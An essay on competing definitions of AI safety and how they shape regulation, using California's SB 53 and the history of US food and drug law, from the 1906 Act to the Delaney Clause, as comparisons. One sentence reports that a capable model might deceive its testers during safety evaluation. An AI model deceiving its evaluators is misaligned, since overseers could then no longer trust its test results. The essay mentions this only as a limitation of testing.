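# Who defines AI safety, and how the definition shapes regulation

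## What a legal definition of safety decides

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which harms the term covers. Specialists at a US National Science Foundation workshop offered definitions ranging from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) concludes that no one concise definition exists. This is a bigger problem for lawmakers than for researchers, because the meaning of "safe" in a statute can determine whether a company must test a product, withdraw it or pay for the damage it causes.

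### The meanings in use

In most of the policy debate, "AI safety" has one of three meanings. The catastrophic-risk meaning is the prevention of mass death, very large damage or loss of human control over AI. A model that guides a terrorist through making a nerve agent is unsafe in this sense.

In the content meaning, safety concerns what a system says or shows, so a chatbot that produces racist abuse is unsafe. This meaning has a precedent at social media companies, where "trust and safety" teams write and enforce rules about what users may post. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, draws on years of such work, some of it at TikTok, and argues that these teams and AI safety researchers face similar problems but mostly work separately.

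In the product-harm sense, AI safety means preventing injury to people who use a system or are affected by it, as with a car or a toaster. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes lawsuits of this kind, in which plaintiffs allege that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides and discouraged young users from seeking help.

In practice, the meanings of safety overlap. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that a safety evaluation of a language model might test for both hate speech and instructions for synthesizing dangerous chemicals.

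The narrower security meaning of AI safety, which covers only crime and threats to the state, entered government in February 2025, when the UK turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and adds that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, however, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that risks might also come "from the models themselves", which keeps loss of control under consideration.

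Engineers distinguish safety from security differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. By that definition, a chatbot harming an ordinary user is a safety problem, and a user trying to trick it into giving weapon instructions is a security problem. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that Chinese engineers have long used a single word, *anquan*, for both.

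Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is biased lending or a pandemic. They think the definition matters because it affects which researchers count as experts and are heard in politics. Their argument is persuasive for a research field but weaker for a statute, which has to name the harm it addresses before anyone can comply with it. LawAI gives the example of two state laws that the press has called landmark AI legislation, although Colorado's addresses bias in automated decisions and California's addresses catastrophes. Safety may also be what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, in which case no argument could settle its meaning.

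### The four parts of a safety standard

Besides a choice of harms, a legal standard of safety needs a threshold, meaning the amount or likelihood of harm above which something counts as unsafe. It also needs a burden of proof, meaning a rule for who must show that something is safe or unsafe, and by when. And it needs a decider, the body whose judgment has legal effect, which might be a company, an agency, an auditor, a court or a legislature.

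A dispute about benzene shows how much can depend on the parts of a safety definition other than the harm. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, cut the permitted concentration in air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had not found that exposure at 10 parts per million had ever caused leukemia. Its policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

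In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a lower court's decision to strike down the limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of four, reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". A workplace was unsafe only if it posed a significant risk, and OSHA had to show that risk before it could impose requirements on employers. Justice William Rehnquist agreed that the limit was invalid, but for a different reason. He argued that Congress had not told the agency how safe was safe enough, and so had handed it a choice that belonged to the legislature. The other four justices dissented. All nine had the same studies, but the evidence about low doses was so thin that whichever side had the burden of proof was likely to lose.

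The burden can also fall before a product goes on sale, through licences and compulsory tests, or afterwards, through lawsuits. The prospect of a lawsuit may still make a company careful earlier. According to LawAI, rules that apply before sale suit irreversible harms, but they require lawmakers to predict those harms, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses. It adds that under rules that apply after sale, victims bear the loss first and must then seek compensation through a slow and expensive process.

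Legislatures often fix some of these parts in a definitions clause, the section that sets the meaning of key words within a statute. Courts take such clauses literally. The National Law Review describes a Supreme Court case about who counts as a whistleblower. The Securities and Exchange Commission argued for a broad reading that would serve the law's objectives, but the Court rejected it because "when a statute includes an explicit definition, we must follow that definition", even where ordinary usage differs.

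California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which it identifies as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. The legislature set those numbers but left large developers to decide the threshold at which a model's capabilities could pose a risk of that size.

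Definitional control is the power to set any of the four parts. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and their allies have seized this power. In their account, public bodies never settled how much risk from AI is acceptable, so developers did, and in doing so removed the established meaning of engineering terms such as "safety case". They contrast the developers with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and a founder of risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, but held that the technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring risk.

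The paper is an advocacy paper, mostly about military AI. Its claim that technologists alone are setting the tolerances goes too far, since California's legislature set at least two of the numbers, but Senate Bill 53 does support the claim on capability thresholds. The law also requires a state department to recommend updates every year to some of its definitions, including which models and developers count as "frontier", but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk".

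### Who answers to whom

A legal definition of safety can supply the standards for holding an actor accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain its conduct to a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates accountability from merely handing over information. *LAAF* (2026), which adapts the idea to applications built on language models, counts the standards by which the forum judges as a separate element of accountability.

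A forum that enforces a legal definition of safety has no basis for questioning a company about harms the definition leaves out. The definition's threshold sets how bad things must get before the company has to explain anything. The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing, and so who has a reason to collect it. Who decides whether a product is safe arguably matters most, because a company that makes that decision itself doesn't have to answer to any forum for it.

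Senate Bill 53 is a mixed case. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and described transparency as its means of ensuring safety and accountability. Transparency alone does not meet Bovens's test, because publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to scrutinize it. But the law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, not mislead anyone about them, and report critical incidents to a state office, with civil penalties for violations. A developer can therefore be penalized for ignoring its own threshold, but probably not for choosing a lax one, since the law sets no minimum.

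### One chatbot under four meanings

Suppose a company's chatbot refuses every request for help making a weapon but sometimes insults people. Over several weeks, it encourages a distressed teenager to self-harm, and the teenager ends up in hospital.

This chatbot is safe in the catastrophic-risk sense because it refuses to help with the weapon. The hospital case involved one serious injury, while Senate Bill 53's definition requires more than fifty, and encouraging self-harm is not among the kinds of incident the law lists. The law therefore doesn't require the company to report the case or answer to anyone for it. If the chatbot ran on a model trained with less than 10^26 computing operations, the law would not apply even if the chatbot did help with the weapon.

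Defining safety by content gives the opposite result. The insults and the encouragement are both failures, even if the teenager had ignored every word. It is less clear who holds the company responsible for them. Where the only rules are the company's own, the company judges its own compliance. An American legislature that wants to take over that role has to contend with the First Amendment's protection of speech. LawAI notes, for example, that federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California.

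The chatbot is unsafe as a consumer product because of what happened to the teenager, and its good record on weapons is no defence. The insults probably would not matter unless they injured someone. The company does have to answer to a court, but only after the injury and only if the family sues. The family would ordinarily have to prove that the chatbot contributed to what happened. LawAI explains that this is difficult because many things affect a teenager's mental health and the company is often the only one with data on how the user behaved.

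The chatbot passes again under the security meaning. The UK government put bias and free speech outside its institute's focus, and the teenager's case resembles none of the crimes it named, although the list was only illustrative. A failure on weapons would have counted, but the company probably would not have been held accountable even then. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, whether or not its name still contains "safety". The UK press release describes research and evidence for policymakers and does not mention penalties. The American counterpart has depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with cars, for which a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards.

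A company could truthfully report that its chatbot had passed a government's safety tests in the same month that a family sued the company.

### Why food and drug law is a useful comparison

American lawmakers have regulated food and drugs for more than a century and have changed what "safe" requires several times, so we can see what happens when a legislature moves the threshold or shifts the burden of proof for much the same kinds of product. Under the current federal rule for food additives, eCFR's *§ 170.3 Definitions*, a substance is safe if competent scientists are reasonably certain that it "is not harmful under the conditions of its intended use". The rule states that complete certainty is impossible. New drugs also need premarket approval, so nobody may sell one until a regulator has accepted the evidence about it.

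The most serious limit of the comparison concerns the phrase "intended use". A preservative has a known purpose and a probable dose, and the rule requires anyone judging its safety to consider how much people will consume. A general-purpose model, however, may draft both school essays and medical summaries. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models known as the Columbia Convening, holds that nobody can assure AI safety without considering an intended use, since the harms people accept in education differ from those they accept in healthcare.

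Additives mainly harm the people who eat them, whereas a model can contribute to the death of someone who has never used it. A model's output is also often speech, which the US Constitution protects. Testing is less settled for models too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers doubt whether watching a model's behaviour can provide enough assurance, partly because a capable model might deceive its testers.

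The analogy therefore fits the product-harm meaning best, because that meaning involves a product, a user and an injury that a doctor can examine. It fits the catastrophic-risk meaning much less well, because a regulator would have to judge the chance of a rare disaster that might never show up in a trial.

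## Food and drug law from 1906 to 1938

U.S. Congress' *Pure Food Act* (1906), better known as the Pure Food and Drugs Act, was the first comprehensive American law on food and drugs. It prohibited companies from shipping "adulterated" or "misbranded" goods across state lines. It defined both words with lists and did not use the word "safe". Officials, juries and judges spent the next three decades arguing about what the lists covered. In 1937 more than 100 people died from a medicine that was dangerous in a way the lists did not cover. The following year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

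### What the 1906 Act prohibited

Adulteration concerned the contents of a product. Food was adulterated if the maker had diluted it, used a substitute, removed a valuable part or coloured it to hide damage, or if it was rotten or came from a diseased animal. Most of these are ways of cheating a buyer. The closest thing to a safety standard was a clause covering food with an added poisonous or harmful ingredient "which may render such article injurious to health".

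Drugs had no equivalent clause. A drug sold under a name in the official reference books, such as the United States Pharmacopoeia, had to meet the book's standard of strength, quality and purity, unless the seller plainly stated a different standard on the label. Any other drug only had to meet the standard its seller claimed. A company could therefore legally sell a dangerous medicine if it described the contents correctly.

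A product was misbranded if its label was "false or misleading in any particular" or if it imitated another product. The label of a medicine containing alcohol, opium, cocaine, heroin or certain other substances had to state the amount.

Companies did not need permission to sell a food or drug. The Bureau of Chemistry, part of the Department of Agriculture, examined samples of goods that companies were already making or selling. If a sample seemed to break the law, the Secretary of Agriculture gave the company a hearing and then passed the evidence to a federal prosecutor, who could charge the shipper or ask a court to seize the goods. In a seizure case, either side could demand a jury. The fine for a first offence of illegal shipping was at most $200.

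Congress was stricter at the border. Officials there could turn away imports that were "otherwise dangerous to the health of the people", even if they were neither adulterated nor misbranded.

### Who judged whether food was injurious

Harvey Wiley, the chemist who ran the Bureau, had started gathering evidence about injury well before the Act passed. According to *The Early Years*, a history from the American Oil Chemists' Society, he wanted to know whether food makers should ever use preservatives and, if so, which ones and how much. He also hoped that proof of harm, not just of cheating, would win support for a national law. Congress funded his research in 1902, three years after he first asked.

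Wiley fed the preservatives to volunteers from the Department of Agriculture in a dining room in the Bureau's basement. American Heritage's *Who Put the Borax in Dr. Wiley's Butter* describes the first trial, which tested the borax compounds that sellers used to make old butter seem new. Six of the men ate a normal ration plus measured doses of boracic acid, which they could not taste or smell, while the assistant surgeon-general made sure they did not get too much. A Washington Post reporter called the volunteers "the poison squad". The Food and Drug Administration, which later took over the Bureau's regulatory work, recounts in its own history that volunteers in teams of twelve also took large doses of salicylic acid, formaldehyde, sulphuric acid, sodium benzoate and copper salts. Doses in the trials ranged from 0.2 to 4 grams.

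Wiley concluded that borax disturbed appetite, digestion and general health, whether the men took small doses for a long time or large doses for a short time. He later condemned most of the other preservatives. The trials were reasonable evidence that these substances could do harm, but much weaker evidence that the amounts in ordinary food did. They also revealed little about the effects on children or the sick, since Wiley had recruited healthy young men.

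Food manufacturers objected, and in 1908 the government set up the Referee Board of Consulting Scientific Experts to review findings like his. The board, chaired by the Johns Hopkins chemist Ira Remsen, ran its own feeding trials and reported in 1909 that small amounts of sodium benzoate did not injure health. The department then allowed benzoate in food if the label disclosed it.

In *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law*, Wiley (1929) recalls that the Secretary of Agriculture, before leaving on holiday, ordered the department's editor not to print the Bureau's benzoate results, but the editor misunderstood and rushed them to the printer. Wiley's book is partisan, but *Distillations*, the magazine of the Science History Institute, also reports that a secretary of agriculture suppressed his work.

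The Act's wording helps explain the quarrel. Congress had assigned the Bureau of Chemistry to examine samples and had not mentioned a referee board. But the Bureau's opinion had no legal force by itself, because the Secretary passed cases to prosecutors and a court decided them. If the Secretary accepted Remsen's view of benzoate, he would send no benzoate cases to court, so the choice of scientific adviser could settle the matter before a judge or jury heard it.

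### How the courts read the words

The misbranding rule reached the U.S. Supreme Court first, in *United States v. Johnson* (1911). The defendant had shipped tablets and liquids sold as "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer". Prosecutors alleged that the products were worthless and that he knew it. The labels also carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act".

The Court assumed that the claims of a cure were false but ruled six to three that they were legal. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the ban on false labels covered only statements about a product's identity, possibly including its strength, quality and purity. Congress's specific examples of misbranding all concerned identity. Since a shipper could break the law unknowingly, Holmes also thought Congress was more likely to have meant mistakes about contents than "mistaken praise". Finally,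 he inferred the law's scope from Congress's decision to leave the question to the Bureau of Chemistry, which was a sensible choice for judging ingredients but a strange one for judging medical effects.

Justice Charles Evans Hughes dissented. He conceded that many claims about medicines were matters of opinion, but thought the Act covered those that were "downright falsehoods". He showed that the Senate had passed wording confined to ingredients, and that Congress had then broadened it to cover any statement "regarding such article". In nearly thirty earlier cases, sellers accused of making false claims had pleaded guilty or offered no defence. Hughes seems to have had the better argument about what Congress intended, but the majority sided with Holmes.

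Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which prohibited "false and fraudulent" claims about a drug's curative effect. Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the amendment only partly repaired the damage from the Johnson decision. The difficulty was the word "fraudulent". In *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted charges that the sellers had made false claims with intent to deceive, so a prosecutor had to prove that intent as well as the falsity of the claims. Cavers gives the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics. It was harmless in itself, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. Its producer was tried under the Sherley Amendment and acquitted.

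The U.S. Supreme Court considered the food clause in *United States v. Lexington Mill & Elevator Company* (1914). The government had seized 625 sacks of flour that a Nebraska mill had bleached with nitrogen peroxide gas. The process left traces of nitrites, about 1.8 parts per million measured as nitrogen, and witnesses for the government and the mill disagreed about whether these could harm people. The trial judge told the jurors that they did not need to settle the point, because the test was "the character—not the quantity—of the added substance". Under this reading, food was illegal if it contained any amount of an added poison.

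The Supreme Court rejected the judge's instruction and sent the case back for a new trial. Justice William Day wrote that Congress had banned only those added poisons that "may" make the food injurious, and that the government had to prove this flour met the test. He gave "may" its ordinary meaning of possibility. Flour goes into bread, cake and gravy, and the old, the weak and the sick eat it as well as the strong. The flour was illegal if the added substance might possibly injure any of them, but legal if it could not injure anyone "by any possibility, when the facts are reasonably considered".

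The ruling put the burden of proof on the government. It also set a low threshold that favoured consumers, since a possible injury to one frail person was enough, but the burden of proof seems to have mattered more in practice. Cavers, who advised the Department of Agriculture on new legislation in the 1930s, reports that officials found it "exceedingly difficult" to convince juries that a seemingly tiny amount of poison was dangerous. OSHA had the same difficulty with low doses of benzene in 1980.

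The courts also had to decide what counted as an "added" ingredient. When the government seized Coca-Cola because of its caffeine, the lower courts held that the caffeine was not "added" because it was part of the recipe. The government therefore lost without a verdict on whether the caffeine was harmful. In 1916 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts, ruling that an ingredient could be "added" even if it was part of the recipe.

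### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an effective new treatment for streptococcal infections, available as tablets and powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial chemical that causes kidney failure. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The product was 72 percent diethylene glycol, according to Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide*. Massengill sent out 633 shipments of it.

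On October 11, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients were dying. Many of the victims were children with sore throats, who were ill and in severe pain for one to three weeks. Massengill had already sent telegrams asking for the product back, but it did not warn that the drug was lethal until the FDA insisted. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for the remaining bottles. An inspector found one on a patient's grave. They and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The rest killed more than 100 people in 15 states. *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, from the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, gives the total as 105.

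The FDA had no power to act against a drug for being poisonous or untested. The 1906 clause on poisonous ingredients applied to food, so it would have covered the same solvent if Massengill had put it in a raspberry drink. The FDA seized the bottles as misbranded, because "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and this product contained none. As Ballentine points out, the agency could not have charged the company with anything if Massengill had called the product a "solution". The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* estimates that the seizures saved as many as 4,000 lives.

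Massengill paid a $26,000 fine, the legal maximum according to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*. The company's owner, Samuel Evans Massengill, expressed regret for the deaths but said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, complained that the law had forced the agency to rely on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

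### Proof of safety before sale

Campbell was already campaigning for a new law. Officials had begun drafting one in 1933, and drug companies, food producers and newspapers that feared losing advertising had opposed the bill during its more than four years in Congress. Cavers doubts that any of the earlier versions would have prevented the deaths. Those versions would have let the FDA seize the elixir because it was dangerous, but only once it was on sale.

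After the disaster, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to keep a drug off the market until the Secretary of Agriculture had found it "not unsafe for use", unless experts already recognized it as safe. Congress adopted a weaker version, taken from a similar House bill. Section 505 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) required a company to file an application before selling a new drug. The application had to include full reports of the drug's safety tests, its ingredients and composition, a description of how it was made, and the proposed labelling.

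The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the Secretary objected. The Secretary could postpone that date, but to no later than 180 days after filing. To block the drug, the Secretary had to offer the company a hearing and then issue an order of refusal. The broad grounds for refusal included inadequate testing, results that "do not show that such drug is safe", and not having enough information to decide. The Secretary could also suspend a drug later if experience showed it was unsafe, and the company could appeal either decision to a federal court.

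Under the 1938 Act, the company had to produce the evidence that a new drug was safe, and the government could veto its sale. If officials did nothing for sixty days, the company could sell the drug. The FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* calls this "pre-market approval", which is right about who had to produce the evidence, but Congress did not require a positive approval until 1962.

Congress defined "food", "drug", "label" and "immediate container" in the 1938 Act, but not "safe". It came closest when it defined a "new drug" as one that qualified experts did not generally recognize as safe for use as labelled. Congress did not specify how many side effects were too many, or whether a drug's benefits could make up for its dangers.

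The FDA filled the gap itself. Smith, then head of its New Drug Branch, explained the agency's approach in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* in 1956. "Safety is a relative term," he wrote. The agency wanted a wide margin between the effective dose and the toxic dose for most drugs, but it let companies sell drugs it knew to be dangerous if they could save or prolong life and no safer remedy worked. Officials were therefore weighing benefits under a law whose only test was safety. They probably had to, since few people would ban a risky drug for a fatal disease, but Congress had not told them how to weigh benefits against risks.

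By the end of January 1956 companies had filed 10,350 applications, and 7,365 had taken effect. Companies had withdrawn only about 500, usually because the agency objected that they had not shown the drug to be safe. About 1,800 more were incomplete. Smith thought that most new drugs would probably have been safe without government control, but he argued that preventing even rare injuries justified the system. His figures don't include dangerous drugs that companies abandoned because they expected a refusal.

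### The two standards side by side

Unlike makers of new drugs, food makers still did not have to prove their products safe before selling them under the 1938 Act, and would not have to for additives until 1958. But the Act made any added poison automatically "unsafe" unless manufacturers needed it or could not avoid it, and it required the Secretary to set limits for the unavoidable ones. Prosecutors then had to prove only that a food exceeded the limit. They no longer had to argue about the harm from tiny doses, an argument they had often lost before juries.

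| | 1906 Act | 1938 Act: new drugs | 1938 Act: added poisons in food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Injury from ingredients added to food; deception about food and drugs | Harm from a drug used as labelled | Injury to health |
| Threshold | For food, any possibility of injury to any consumer | "Safe", with no definition | Zero if avoidable; otherwise a limit set by regulation |
| Burden of proof | On the government, after shipment | On the company, before sale | On the government, after shipment, but only to show a breach of the rule or limit |
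| Decider | A judge or jury | The Secretary of Agriculture, subject to appeal | The Secretary for the limits; a court for violations |

The food industry fought hardest over who would decide the limits. Apple growers, who sprayed their trees with lead arsenate, wanted judges to be able to reject the Secretary of Agriculture's scientific findings and substitute their own. Cavers recounts that the Secretary, Henry Wallace, would rather have kept the 1906 Act than accept the version of court review that the House passed. In the final compromise, a court could review the limits but had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supported them.

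Once the burden of proof changed, a lack of safety evidence counted against a new drug. In 1937 Massengill had no safety tests for its elixir, and officials had no legal reason to ask for any. A year later, officials could have kept the elixir off the market because it was untested, provided that the company treated it as a new drug and they objected in time. The first condition was a weakness, because a company that believed its product was not new could start selling it without telling the FDA.

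Drugs already on sale before the Act were also exempt from the new rule if their labels kept the same claims about how to use them. To remove one of these drugs for being dangerous, the government still had to prove the danger in court.

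## How food and drug law has defined "safe" since 1958

Since 1958 Congress has added several definitions of "safe" to the 1938 Act, usually without removing the old ones. Merrill (1978), a former chief counsel of the FDA, called the result a "patchwork" in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*, and objected that the legal test for a substance in food depended on how it got there rather than how dangerous it was. Spinach naturally contains nitrate, so the government can act only if the usual amount would "ordinarily" injure people. Nitrate that a company adds to processed meat must pass a stricter test.

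### Food additives

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 required a company to petition the FDA before using a new additive. Under U.S. Code's *Food additives* (2013), the petition must include full reports of safety tests and a practical method for measuring the additive in food. The FDA must refuse the petition if the data "fails to establish" that the proposed use will be safe, so a lack of evidence counts against the company, as it does for new drugs.

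The statute defines "safe" only as referring to the health of people and animals. The test of "reasonable certainty" of no harm came from the congressional committees behind the amendment, and the FDA later adopted it as a regulation. Under the regulation, published in the eCFR, officials must consider an additive together with related chemicals in people's diet and apply a safety factor to animal results. The usual factor is 100, so if rats show no harm at 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 5 milligrams per kilogram.

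This test leaves out an additive's benefits. A company must show that a preservative works, and the FDA may not allow more of it than is needed. But as Merrill explains, the agency can give no weight to the additive's economic value, so a useful additive must be as safe as a trivial one.

### Ingredients that companies judge for themselves

The amendment exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe, a category known as GRAS. Congress wanted to spare the makers of salt, vinegar and other familiar ingredients from filing petitions. It did not say who should decide whether the experts agreed.

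FDA rules make GRAS status harder to earn than approval, because the scientific evidence must be as good as a petition would need and must also be generally available to experts. In practice, the company decides whether it has met that standard. Perrone (2026), in *FDA’s new additive list isn’t a ban — and won’t be checked*, reports that the FDA policed the exemption for years but found the work slow and expensive. In 1997 it began letting companies reach their own conclusions, and they do not have to tell the agency. Food industry officials say their internal reviews are as rigorous as the FDA's, but outsiders cannot check this while the reviews stay private.

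Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) traces the current reform to March 10, 2025, when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the FDA to explore ending companies' right to decide for themselves that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). Companies would keep that right under the rule the FDA proposed on August 11, 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), they would have to notify the FDA of their GRAS conclusions, with some exceptions, but could sell an ingredient before filing and while the agency reviewed the notice. The FDA concedes that it has no authority to require approval. Failing to notify would not in itself break the food law, but the FDA would consider it when choosing which ingredients to review.

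A company could send a short notice for an ingredient already on sale, giving the ingredient's name, its uses and proof of earlier sales. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026) notes that this notice would not have to include the safety analysis. The FDA would publish a list of these ingredients. Susan Mayne, who used to run the agency's food program, told Perrone that being on the list "would not mean FDA thinks the ingredient is safe" and that most ingredients would still go unreviewed.

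The FDA's best argument for the rule is that it has repeatedly learned of potentially unsafe or unlawful uses only after products were on sale or people had reported harm. Covington lists tara flour, caffeinated alcoholic drinks and the herb ashwagandha among these cases. Notification would help the FDA learn of such uses sooner, but the company would still decide whether a use was safe unless the FDA stepped in.

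As of early December 2026, the rule is only a proposal, and public comments are due by December 9. If the FDA adopts it unchanged, companies will have about 20 months from publication before they must file full notices. In *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026), Arnall Golden Gregory expects a significant legal challenge. Funding may be another obstacle. In *RFK Jr’s food policy priorities need more resources to implement*, Zimmerman (2026) reports that Heidi Overton, the nominee to lead the FDA, said the agency needs more support to carry out the plan.

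New York's legislature has passed a stricter disclosure bill that would require companies to give the state the scientific basis for their GRAS conclusions (Venable, *New York's Food Safety and Chemical Disclosure Act*, 2026). The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, argues that this would fill the gap the federal proposal leaves for ingredients already in food (CSPI, 2026). The bill was still awaiting the governor's signature on August 10.

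### A threshold of zero

The 1958 amendment also contains the Delaney Clause, named after New York congressman James Delaney. The clause treats an additive as unsafe if it causes cancer in people or animals that swallow it, or if another appropriate test shows that it can cause cancer. Congress put similar clauses into its laws on colour additives in 1960 and animal drugs in 1968.

The FDA's parent department at first thought the clause redundant, because the general safety test already covered cancer. Merrill quotes its letter to Congress, which called it "anomalous" to single out one class of diseases but accepted the clause if it would calm people's fears. Two years later the department's head, Arthur Flemming, gave a better reason for it. He told Congress that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, so officials had no basis for using discretion even if Congress gave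 them any.

The Delaney Clause left officials some discretion in judging whether an additive caused cancer. They could decide whether a test was appropriate and whether the tumours it produced counted. The FDA allowed selenium in animal feed, for example, on the theory that high doses damaged the liver and only the damage led to cancer. But once the agency found that an additive caused cancer, it could not consider the dose or the benefits. By Merrill's count, the FDA banned 14 food constituents between the early 1950s and 1977 for causing cancer in animals, but it expressly invoked the clause for only three.

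One of the three was saccharin, then the only approved sweetener without calories. In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would have to ban saccharin because a Canadian study had found that it caused cancer in rats. Congressman James Martin objected that a significant effect had appeared only when two generations of rats ate 2.5 grams per kilogram of body weight every day. For a 60-kilogram adult, that would be 150 grams a day. Toxicologists use such large doses because a small risk would otherwise go unnoticed in a limited number of short-lived rats.

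After a public outcry, Congress blocked the ban in November 1977 for 18 months, required a warning label instead, and then kept extending the delay. The FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. Congress dropped the label in 2000, after scientists had concluded that the rats' tumours came from a process that does not occur in people.

Merrill's figures show that being classed as an "additive" could matter more than the size of the risk. The FDA estimated that drinking one can of saccharin-sweetened soda a day would cause at most four bladder cancers per 10,000 people, and possibly none. It estimated that aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on peanuts, would cause 24 to 110 cancers per 10,000 people at the levels the agency permitted. The Delaney Clause did not apply to aflatoxin because the FDA classed it as an unavoidable contaminant rather than an additive.

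### Why better detection made the clause stricter

The law treats a substance as a food additive if people can reasonably expect its use to make it part of food, and this includes chemicals that seep out of packaging. In 1958 chemists typically measured such traces in parts per million. Later instruments could find parts per billion or less, so a plastic that had seemed to leave nothing behind might turn out to be adding a chemical to food. Meanwhile, toxicologists were testing more substances and finding more carcinogens. The clause therefore prohibited more of what people ate, even if their diet had not changed.

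Congress made this dependence explicit in 1962, when it allowed carcinogens in animal feed if no residue "will be found" in the meat by methods the government approved. The legal limit was therefore the smallest amount the approved method could detect. Officials could lower it by approving a more sensitive method, without any new evidence of harm.

The FDA looked for ways to ignore very small amounts of chemicals in food. In *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979), a case about plastic drink bottles, a federal appeals court agreed that the agency could disregard a negligible amount of a chemical passing into a drink. The FDA later exempted packaging chemicals from the additive rules if they made up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of the diet and were not known carcinogens.

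In the 1980s the FDA went further and argued that the Delaney Clause itself had an unwritten exception for trivial risks. It approved two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in animals, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, after estimating that the lifetime risk of cancer was at most 1 in 19 billion from the first and 1 in 9 million from the second. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the risks were trivial but ruled the approvals illegal because Congress had written a flat prohibition for colour additives.

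*Les v. Reilly* (1992) extended the same reasoning to pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could weigh the risks of a pesticide on raw crops against the need for an adequate food supply. But if processing concentrated the residue above the limit for the raw crop, the law treated the residue as a food additive. The EPA could therefore allow a slightly carcinogenic pesticide on tomatoes but have to prohibit it in ketchup. The appeals court in San Francisco refused to let the EPA keep permitting four pesticides whose risks the agency considered negligible.

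The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and created one standard for raw and processed food. The EPA must find a reasonable certainty of no harm from a person's total exposure, including drinking water and household use. It must also add a tenfold safety margin for infants and children unless reliable data support a different one. The House passed the law by 417 votes to 0, perhaps because food producers escaped the zero threshold and consumer groups got protection for children and tight limits on weighing health against farming benefits.

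The clause still applies to other additives and to colours. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets, because it had caused cancer in male rats. The agency said the tumours came from a hormonal process that humans do not share, and that the evidence did not show a danger to people. It had banned the dye in cosmetics on similar evidence in 1990 but left it in food for another 35 years, until CSPI and other groups petitioned. Food makers have until January 2027 to remove it. FDLI's *Food Additive Reform* describes a similar case, in which the FDA's detailed assessments of artificial flavours showed no risk to public health, but the agency explained that the clause required it to act anyway.

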